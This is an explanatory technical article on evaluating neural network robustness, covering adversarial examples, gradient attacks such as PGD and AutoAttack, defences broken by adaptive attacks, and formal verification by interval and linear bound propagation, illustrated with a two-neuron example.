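# Formal evaluation of neural network robustness and the safety-critical domains that need it

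## What does it mean to evaluate a neural network's robustness?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples during training. Robustness is its ability to keep giving acceptable outputs when its inputs change. Engineers evaluate robustness in two main ways. In adversarial testing, they search for an input that makes the network go wrong, though a better search might find one that they missed. In formal evaluation, also called verification, they try to prove that a stated set of inputs contains no such input. The proof applies only to that set.

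The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define robustness broadly. The first part of their *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2021) describes it as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", including hardware failure. Nobody can test or prove performance under "any circumstances", so an evaluator has to state which inputs are in question and what counts as a wrong answer. Much of the field's vocabulary exists to state those two things exactly.

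### The network as a function

To a computer, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. An image classifier is a function f that turns this list into one score for each possible class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

The function works in layers, and the output of each layer is the input of the next. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each result. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common activation function and the easiest to reason about. It returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0.

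The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describe a network of this kind with three ReLU neurons that returns the larger of two numbers, using the identity max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. Bollig then changes the weights, keeping the same wiring, and remarks that it is less clear what the new network computes. If this is already less clear with three neurons, reading the weights is a hopeless way to check a network with millions of neurons.

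A classifier's margin on an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. If a picture of a red traffic light scores 4.1 for red, 2.6 for green and 0.3 for amber, the margin is 1.5. The classifier's answer is correct as long as the margin stays above zero, so we can check whether changes to the picture could make the answer wrong by finding how low they can push the margin.

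### Adversarial examples

The margin can disappear under changes that a person would not notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and used an optimisation procedure to look for a very small change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. The altered images looked the same as the originals, but AlexNet labelled all the ones printed in the paper "ostrich".

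The same researchers compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of the classifications correct. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none correct. Random noise rarely changes an image in a harmful direction, so a network can pass a test with noisy images even when almost every image in the test has an adversarial input close to it.

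Networks much newer than AlexNet still have this weakness. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained one classifier to imitate a robust network on unaltered images only. The classifier correctly labelled 81.32% of held-out images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy fell to 0.52% under a standard suite of attacks that could shift each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

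### From "a small change" to an exact question

A claim of robustness needs a perturbation set, the set of inputs over which the claim holds. Researchers most often use all inputs within a distance ε of a given input x, and measure distance in the maximum norm, which is the largest change in any single number. In symbols:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

This set is the ε-ball around x. Every pixel may move, each independently of the others, but none by more than ε.

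Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for measuring change this way. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to smaller differences. In their best-known demonstration, a change of ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, switched the GoogLeNet classifier's label for a picture from "panda" to "gibbon". They attribute this to tiny changes adding up. If a neuron sums n inputs with weights of average size m, then shifting every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by εmn. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the sum shifts by more than 10.

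Even a small ball contains too many images to test them all. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and ε = 8/255 lets each take up to 17 settings, which gives up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ combinations.

The ε-ball is a convention, though, and an evaluator can choose another set. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green changes a network's answer from red light to green light. A large change to one pixel lies outside any small ε-ball, so a proof over the ball would not rule out this error. The formal methods part of the ISO/IEC series (2023) gives another kind of perturbation set, which contains all the images produced by rotating a picture of a car by up to 5 degrees.

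A network is locally robust at an input if its answer stays correct over the whole perturbation set around that input. If the output is a quantity, such as a steering angle, the answer must stay within a stated tolerance. An adversarial example is any input in the perturbation set for which the answer is wrong. A proof of local robustness for one photograph of a car does not extend to the next photograph. Global robustness would cover every valid input. ISO/IEC note that it is easier to specify when the inputs have a physical meaning, as in a system that keeps aircraft apart. Specifying which lists of 150,528 numbers are valid photographs is much harder.

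Local robustness is one case of a more general question. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) formulates this question as whether, given a set of inputs X and an output property ψ, ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. An x in X for which ψ fails is a counterexample. For local robustness, X is the perturbation set and ψ is the property that the margin is positive.

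Other requirements fit the same form:

- An if-then range requirement restricts the output whenever the inputs fall in a given region. If the gap to the car ahead is under 20 metres and the closing speed is above 10 metres per second, the braking command must be at least 0.8.
- Monotonicity requires the output to move in one direction only as an input rises. A nearer obstacle must never produce weaker braking. This compares two runs of the network, so x stands for a pair of inputs and f for two copies of the network side by side.

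Bollig adds fairness, which requires that changing a sensitive attribute not change a decision, and the equivalence of two networks. Nobody can state mathematically the requirement people have in mind for an image classifier, that it should say "dog" when the picture shows a dog. Bollig observes that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Local robustness avoids this problem by taking the right answer from a labelled example and requiring only that the network's answer stay the same for nearby inputs.

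### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to check by hand makes these definitions concrete. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

y(x) = c − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Here c is a fixed constant, and safety requires y to be positive. In the terms of the general question, X is the interval from −1 to 1 and ψ is the statement y > 0. Three inputs give these values:

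| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | c |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | c − 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | c |

With c = 0.6, the outputs are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.6, all positive. With c = 0.4, the middle output is −0.1, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample. Testing only the two ends of the interval would give 0.4 both times and miss it.

### Three families of method

ISO/IEC divide methods for assessing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on chosen datasets and compare the result with a threshold. Formal methods try to prove that a property holds over a whole domain of inputs. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, as in a field trial.

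In the 2021 overview, ISO/IEC treat the families of methods as complementary, each giving only a partial indication of robustness. The later parts of the series distinguish their roles more sharply. Part 2, on formal methods, has been an international standard since 2023, while Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in mid-2026. In that draft, ISO/IEC (2025) present formal methods as a way to show that performance holds under local variation, and statistical methods as a way to explore the variation more widely. That seems a fair description of the trade-off, since a proof covers every point in a small region and a dataset covers only scattered points in a large one.

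The names can mislead because machine-learning researchers call a result "empirical" when it comes from an attack, a search procedure that looks for adversarial examples. The ISO/IEC draft instead covers adversarial robustness under statistical methods, and the empirical family in the 2021 overview consists mostly of trials and human judgement.

### Proved, broken or undecided

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a set, or to find a counterexample. It can also stop without an answer. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds.

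Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returns "inconclusive" for every query is sound. Completeness takes a lot of computation, so many verifiers give it up for speed and compute limits on the outputs that are certain to be valid but may be loose. An inconclusive result from such a verifier is not evidence against the network, because the property may hold by a wide margin even when the limits are too loose to show it.

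A successful attack proves that a network is not robust, since anyone can run the network on the adversarial example and see the wrong answer, but a failed attack doesn't show that the network is robust, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example.

Researchers combine attacks and verifiers to estimate true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network answers correctly over the whole perturbation set. Suppose a network mislabels 40 of 100 test images, some from the start and the rest under attack. Its empirical robust accuracy, the share it answers correctly even under attack, is 60%. If a sound verifier then proves local robustness for 45 of the remaining 60 images, the certified accuracy, the share answered correctly and proved locally robust, is 45%. The other 15 images are undecided because the attack found no adversarial example and the verifier did not prove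 that none exists. True robust accuracy is therefore at least 45% and at most 60%. Adding a stronger attack can only lower the upper bound, and adding a better verifier can only raise the lower one.

The gap between a network's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy may be narrow or very wide. Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with verification in mind, and at ε = 2/255 its accuracy was 68.39% under attack and its certified accuracy was 65.08%. The network it learned from was trained only against attacks and reached 72.41% under attack. The verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so that network's certified accuracy was about zero. It may well be the more robust network, but we can't tell from this evidence because its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between roughly 0 and 72%.

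The lower figure also depends on the verifier. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, examined a digit classifier whose true robust accuracy could be at most 48%. A fast, loose verifier proved 14% of the inputs robust, a slower and tighter one proved 22%, and the two in sequence proved 36%. The weights were the same throughout. A low certified accuracy can thus be the fault of the network or of the verifier, and the number alone does not reveal which. (Readers who go to the original should know that Maleki and colleagues call the proved share "empirical robust accuracy", the reverse of the usual sense.)

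### What makes a domain safety-critical

A domain is safety-critical when a wrong output can lead to death, injury or serious damage. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name autonomous vehicles, avionics and medical diagnosis. The danger comes from the network's role in a larger system. A classifier that mistakes a red light for a green one may kill someone if it is used in a car, but is only a nuisance if it is used to sort a photo album. Even in a car, Kwiatkowska and Zhang point out, much depends on whether a fallback catches the mistake.

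Engineers in safety-critical domains have long had to justify how they design, build and test software. Many of their standards assign software an assurance level based on how bad its failure would be. The level sets how rigorously engineers must develop and verify the software. The support a developer offers an assessor can include formal evidence, which is a mathematical proof about a model or program. Formal evidence takes substantial resources to produce, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend it for safety-critical and security-critical uses, with less demanding diagnostic methods for the rest.

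## What can adversarial testing show, and what can it not?

When a proof is impractical, an engineer can still attack the network and count the inputs on which the attacks fail. Most attacks use the gradient, which is the list of rates at which some quantity changes as each input number changes. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the weights, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

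### How a gradient attack works

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues argued that projected gradient descent (PGD) is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can be, and PGD became the field's usual test.

It needs a loss, a single number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which turns the scores z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and takes −log p for the correct class. The traffic light that scored 4.1 for red, 2.6 for green and 0.3 for amber has a probability of 0.80 for red, so the loss is 0.22. Once green's score exceeds red's, red's probability is below a half and the loss is above 0.69.

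The attack then runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point inside the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. This takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the perturbation set. If a pixel value started at 100 on the 0–255 scale and ε is 8 units, a step from 106 to 110 ends at 108.
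5. Repeat from step 2 until the label is wrong or the steps run out. If they run out, restart from another random point.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)) )

where L is the loss and Π is the projection. Goodfellow and colleagues turned their panda into a gibbon with a single step of this kind.

More steps and more restarts make an attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples that PGD generated throughout training, a method known as adversarial training. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also trained a digit classifier, whose accuracy was 93.2% against forty steps from one start and 89.3% against a hundred steps from twenty starts. Each network's weights stayed the same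 between tests, so the stronger attacks lowered accuracy only by searching better for adversarial examples.

They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images to see whether many more restarts would strengthen the attack. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient attacks would not do much better, but conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

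### Testing the two-neuron network

The network y(x) = c − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) shows how a search can miss such a point. With c = 0.45, the outputs at eleven evenly spaced test inputs from −1 to 1 are all positive. The lowest is 0.05, at x = 0.4 and x = 0.6. But y is negative for x between 0.45 and 0.55, reaching −0.05 at x = 0.5, so the network is unsafe and the tests miss it.

A gradient search moves x in whichever direction lowers y. The slope of y is −1 between 0 and 0.5 and +1 above 0.5, so small steps from any positive starting point lead into the failing interval. Below zero the slope is 0, so a search that starts at x = −0.3 never moves and ends with y = 0.45, the highest value the network produces.

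A starting point drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 is positive half the time, so each restart has a 50% chance of finding the failure. The chance that ten restarts all miss it is about one in a thousand. Random testing is far less effective because a random input lands in the failing interval only 5% of the time.

The steps have to be small. With a step of 0.3, a search that starts at x = 0.35 alternates between 0.35 and 0.65 forever, and y stays at 0.1.

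We know the one-half figure only because we can see the whole function. If x could range from −99 to 1, one start in a hundred would be positive, and there would be about a 90% chance that all ten restarts miss. Ten failed searches would look the same to the tester in both cases.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Real networks can have flat regions too, and some designers have introduced them, often unintentionally. Researchers call it gradient masking when an attack has no useful gradient to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, but the usual gradient-based search no longer finds them.

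In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with evidence of robustness in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the network's design and weights. Seven depended on masked gradients, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and one partially. The two that held up both used forms of adversarial training, and the designers of one had reported only 16% accuracy, at about half the usual ε.

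Thermometer encoding shows how masking works. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. As the colour value rises, the code stays constant and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack they had devised for such codes. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forward unchanged but replaced the encoding with a smooth function when they computed the gradient. Their attack, using this approximate gradient, reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding achieved about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

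Other defences altered the image at random before classifying it, which made any single gradient unreliable. The researchers attacked these defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

They also listed signs of masking that a tester can look for. A one-step attack may beat a many-step attack, or random sampling may find adversarial examples where the gradient search found none. The clearest sign is an attack that still fails on some images when it may change them without limit. Such an attack could turn every image the same grey, so any failure is a fault in the search.

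By 2020 most designers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks built to exploit the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences. They defeated all thirteen, although nearly all had already been through some adaptive evaluation.

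The table gives examples from both studies. The images are from CIFAR-10 and ε is about 8/255, with two exceptions. Random resizing was a defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the figures for ensemble diversity are for ε = 0.01.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under an adapted attack | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Turns colour values into staircase codes | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
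| PixelDefend | Swaps the image for a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and border at random | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest outputs in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many networks trained on different yes/no tasks | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
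| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ from one another | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with random others and averages the scores | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The 43.9% for mixup inference is close to the 42.5% that the same network achieved with no defence, so the blending added almost nothing.

Tramèr and colleagues needed only attacks already in the literature to break the ensemble diversity defence. Its designers had run PGD for ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy then fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. Tramèr and colleagues then added an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, and after a few repeats the ensemble classified no image correctly. The designers' testing was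 at fault, and their own published results contained signs of the problem. The ensemble appeared more robust than a state-of-the-art adversarially trained network, and PGD did worse than an attack that differs from it only in the starting point. Both results suggested that the attacks had stopped too early, which was consistent with the small number of steps.

### A fixed set of attacks and a public ranking

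Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences and that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. In the same year, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to automate as much as they could. Their AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose, and so none to choose badly:

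- A version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- The same search runs again with a different loss, aiming at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack uses random search and the network's scores, with no gradients at all.

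The second loss addresses the cross-entropy loss's sensitivity to the scale of the scores. If all the classifier's scores are multiplied by 100, its answer for every image stays the same. But the traffic-light scores become 410, 260 and 30, so the probability of red rounds to exactly 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. The second loss, proposed by Croce and Hein, divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the traffic light, this ratio is 1.5/3.8 before the multiplication and 150/380 after it, so the scale cancels out.

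An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 networks from recent papers and measured lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop was over 10 percentage points for 13 networks and over 30 points for eight. Using a variety of attacks mattered. For example, on one CIFAR-10 network, PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 89.48%, while PGD with the new loss reduced it to zero.

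*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. AutoAttack's four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The leaderboard excludes networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem to classify each image, because these designs tend to defeat standard attacks without making the network more robust. Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a listed network, and the leaderboard then shows the lower figure as the "best known" robust accuracy.

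The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench has an empirical robust accuracy of 73.71% at ε = 8/255. It labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, so the attacks turn a correct label into a wrong one on about 20% of the test images. A network with ordinary training scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. The best robust accuracy in early 2021 was 66.56%. The current leader dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that the newest robust networks are still less accurate on unaltered images than ordinarily trained ones, and that the gap has narrowed but remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

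A fixed set of attacks can miss adversarial examples that other attacks find, and the leaderboard records several such cases. MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after training, raised the leading network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, which would have been a record. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the operation reduced this to 73.10%, below the accuracy of the network without MeanSparse. A network with a differential-equation layer scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% on adversarial examples made for the network it was based on. For a k-winners-take-all network, the designers had reported 52.4%, but accuracy fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under further attacks.

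Researchers are still finding new blind spots in adversarial testing. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines classifiers with extra "dummy" classes. When AutoAttack pushes an image into a dummy class, it counts the changed label as a success and stops, even though the defended system is unharmed. The measured robustness is then too high, because the search ended before it reached an image that would do damage. The paper proposes an attack designed for dummy classes. It covers only one family of defences, so it is narrower than the surveys of 2018 and 2020, but it identifies a familiar fault in which the attack maximises the wrong objective.

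*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews defences and describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose them and adaptive attacks break them. Adversarial training is the main defence to have withstood these attacks, but according to the paper it scales poorly to larger networks and gives little protection against kinds of change not included in the training.

### What a failed attack is worth

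Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender "must show no attack can succeed". A failure found by testing is conclusive unless the network behaves randomly. Tramèr and colleagues describe one such network that misclassified unaltered digits 5–10% of the time, so a single wrong answer from it proved little. A search that finds no failure shows only that a particular procedure, with a particular number of steps and restarts, did not find one.

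The 73.71% figure may be too high, because the attacks can miss adversarial examples on the images already in the test. Such misses can only make the network look more robust than it is, and the attack results don't show by how much. Testing more images would reduce the sampling error but not this one, so the figure shouldn't be read like an opinion poll result with a margin of error. Croce and colleagues note that calculating the true figure exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

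Accuracy under attack may still be very close to the true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave certified accuracy out of their rankings because they consider the bound from attacks typically much tighter. One RobustBench entry supports this view. A small network trained for verification scores 32.64% under attack, and its designers proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, so the attacks overestimated it by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, the attacks alone could not have shown that the gap was so small, and the designers of the thirteen broken defences had also believed that their attacks were close to the best possible.

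Testing has practical advantages over proof. On an image where every attack fails, AutoAttack uses roughly 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further runs of the network, which is modest compared with the 1,000 seconds per image that Melis and colleagues' verifier spent without reaching an answer. The computation for each step grows only with the computation needed to run the network, so an engineer can attack any network that can be run. Square Attack needs only the network's output scores, so it works on a component whose supplier keeps the weights secret. The same approach works on other kinds of input, and Tramèr and colleagues used it to break a defence for speech recognition. Testers can also try physical conditions that nobody knows how to define as a perturbation set, such as a dirty lens, low sun or a sticker on a road sign.

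Most verifiers run an attack before they attempt a proof, since a counterexample settles the question. On the two-neuron network with c = 0.45, a search from x = 0.3 with steps of 0.05 finds the failure within four steps. With c = 0.6, the output never falls below 0.1, so every attack fails, but even a thousand more restarts would not prove that no failure exists.

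## How can a program prove that no perturbation changes the answer?

To prove that the two-neuron network with c = 0.6 is safe, a verifier calculates a lower bound on its output over the perturbation set. If the bound is positive, the output is positive for every input in the set.

The same approach works for a classifier. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes how a verifier adds a layer to the network that subtracts a rival class's score from the correct class's score. The output is then the margin over that rival, and the classifier is locally robust if its margin over every rival stays positive.

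In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) state the task as finding the minimum of the output f(x) over all x in the set. Finding the exact minimum usually takes a lot of computation, so most verifiers start with a lower bound, a number at or below the minimum. A lower bound of 0.05 proves the property, but one of −0.05 leaves it undecided because the true minimum may still be positive.

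### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest lower bound comes from interval arithmetic. The verifier starts with the range of each input and works out a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron receives the sum z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, where each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit:

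lowest z = b + (sum of wᵢlᵢ over the positive weights) + (sum of wᵢuᵢ over the negative weights)

Swapping lᵢ and uᵢ gives the highest z. The ReLU then turns a range from l to u into a range from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

For the two-neuron network with c = 0.6 and x between −1 and 1, the steps are:

- ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
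- x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
- y = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4 and 0.6 − 0 + 1 = 1.6.

The true range of y is 0.1 to 0.6. The bound of −0.4 comes from combining ReLU(x) = 1, which requires x = 1, with ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0.5. No input satisfies both conditions. Interval arithmetic does not account for the two neurons depending on the same input, and in a deep network the resulting looseness in the bounds accumulates from layer to layer.

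### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation accounts for neurons depending on the same input by bounding each neuron with a linear formula instead of two fixed numbers. Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLU, which bends at zero, has to be approximated.

Let l and u be the limits on the value z that enters a neuron. If l is zero or more, the neuron is active over the whole perturbation set and ReLU(z) = z. If u is zero or less, the neuron is inactive and ReLU(z) = 0. Neither case needs any approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is undecided, and the verifier encloses the bent graph between two straight lines:

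αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, at z = l and z = u. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α (unrelated to the step size α of an attack). The verifier can use any slope from 0 to 1, since each gives a valid lower line. Two research groups published this method under the names CROWN and DeepPoly, and LeCates and Wu treat the two as equivalent.

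A lower bound on y needs the chord for any neuron with a negative weight and the lower line for any neuron with a positive weight. In the two-neuron network, the first neuron has weight −1 and its input runs from −1 to 1, so its chord is (x + 1)/2. The second neuron has weight 2, and its lower line is α(x − 0.5). Substituting both gives

y ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + 2α(x − 0.5) = 0.1 − α + (2α − 0.5)x

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its lowest value is at one end of the interval and equals 0.1 − α − |2α − 0.5|. The result depends heavily on the slope:

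| Slope α | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | −0.9 |
| 1 | −2.4 |

A slope of 0 does no better than interval arithmetic, and a slope of 1 does much worse. The best slope is 0.25, where the x terms cancel, but the bound is still negative, so the property remains unproved.

In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output:

1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the values leaving the last hidden layer.
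2. It replaces each of those values with the chord or the lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient.
3. The result is a formula in the values entering that layer, which are themselves weighted sums of the values leaving the layer before. The verifier substitutes those sums.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.

This leaves an inequality of the form f(x) ≥ a·x + k, where a is a list of coefficients, one for each input, and k is a constant. Over the ε-ball around an input x₀, the lowest value of the right-hand side is

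a·x₀ + k − ε Σ|aᵢ|

because the worst case moves every input by ε in the direction that lowers the result.

The lines in step 2 depend on each neuron's limits l and u, so the verifier must find those first. LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, begins with a quick interval pass to find the undecided neurons. It then runs the backward substitution for the hidden neurons that feed a ReLU, skipping those whose interval limits it cannot improve. Tighter limits bring the chord closer to the graph and sometimes show that a neuron was never undecided.

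A real network has a separate slope for each undecided neuron. A common rule sets each slope to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. For the second neuron of our example the rule picks 0, the slope that gives −0.4. The method known as α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to raise the bound. Writing L(x, α) for the straight-line formula that comes out of the substitution, it looks for

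max over α of ( min over x of L(x, α) )

α-CROWN chooses the slopes by following gradients, much as an attack does to find a perturbation. If it gets stuck, the bound is looser than necessary but still valid, because any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. An attack that gets stuck can make the network look more robust than it is. LeCates and Wu note that α-CROWN underlies the top two verifiers in the field's last two annual competitions.

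Other verifiers enclose the reachable values in geometric shapes. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. Every undecided neuron adds a new variable to cover the approximation error. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out that this encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines, so the lower line must have the same slope as the chord. In the two-neuron network, the second neuron's chord happens to have slope 0.25, so a zonotope also gives −0.15. On other networks, CROWN and DeepPoly can generally prove more because they can choose the lower line's slope.

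A star set also uses shared variables, but it can restrict them with any linear constraints. A verifier can therefore split a star set exactly where a neuron switches between inactive and active. If it makes every such split, it gets the exact set of reachable outputs. Skipping some splits takes less computation but gives an approximation.

### Why better slopes are not enough

The lower bound of −0.15 falls below the true minimum of 0.1 because the chord allows values that ReLU(x) cannot take. At x = 0.5, ReLU(x) is 0.5, but the chord allows anything up to 0.75. With ReLU(x) at 0.75 and ReLU(x − 0.5) at its true value of 0, y is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15. A verifier that handles each neuron separately cannot rule out this impossible combination, even with a better choice of slope.

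The reason is that the relaxations above are all convex, which means they contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. The graph of ReLU includes (−1, 0) and (1, 1), so any convex region that contains the graph must also contain (0.5, 0.75), which lies on the segment between them. The smallest such region is the triangle formed by this segment and the lines r = 0 and r = z, where r is the neuron's output. A verifier can impose all three sides at once by solving a linear program, which minimizes a linear formula under linear constraints. On the two-neuron network this also gives −0.15.

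Salman and colleagues proved that the same limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier, applies to a large family of methods, including several that had looked unrelated because they work on the problem's mathematical dual. None of these methods can give a tighter bound than the best convex relaxation of each neuron taken separately.

They then measured how much the barrier matters. For several digit classifiers, they computed the best bound the family allows by solving separate linear programs for the limits of every hidden neuron. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows three networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. I converted their error rates into accuracies.

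| Training | ε | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by a near-exact method | Certified by the best single-neuron relaxation | Certified by a fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| Designed for verification | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

The near-exact method is mixed-integer programming with a limit of one hour per problem, which it often reached on the first two networks. On the adversarially trained network, replacing the fast relaxation with the best possible one raised certified accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and the near-exact method added another 27. Even the best method in the family would therefore have missed most of what the fast relaxation missed. The barrier matters less when training has already made the relaxation fairly tight, as the third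 network shows.

Salman and colleagues trace the slack to three causes. The relaxation treats the neurons in a layer as if their ranges were independent, loose limits in early layers loosen the limits in later ones, and every undecided neuron adds some error.

Despite its general name, the barrier applies only to relaxations that use just the weighted sum z entering a neuron. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it with a tighter relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time but accounts for the separate inputs that make up the sum. This relaxation would not help with the two-neuron network, because each neuron there has only one input.

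### Inequalities that link several neurons

A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that involve two or more neurons together. For the two-neuron network, one such inequality is

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/3 + (2/3)·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both sides of the inequality are linear between the points x = −1, 0, 0.5 and 1, so checking it at those four points proves it for the whole interval. At x = 0.5 the second neuron's output is 0, and the inequality limits ReLU(x) to 0.5, which rules out the impossible value of 0.75. If the verifier uses this inequality instead of the chord and keeps the lower line of slope 0.25 for the second neuron, the x terms cancel again and the bound is exactly 0.1, which proves the property.

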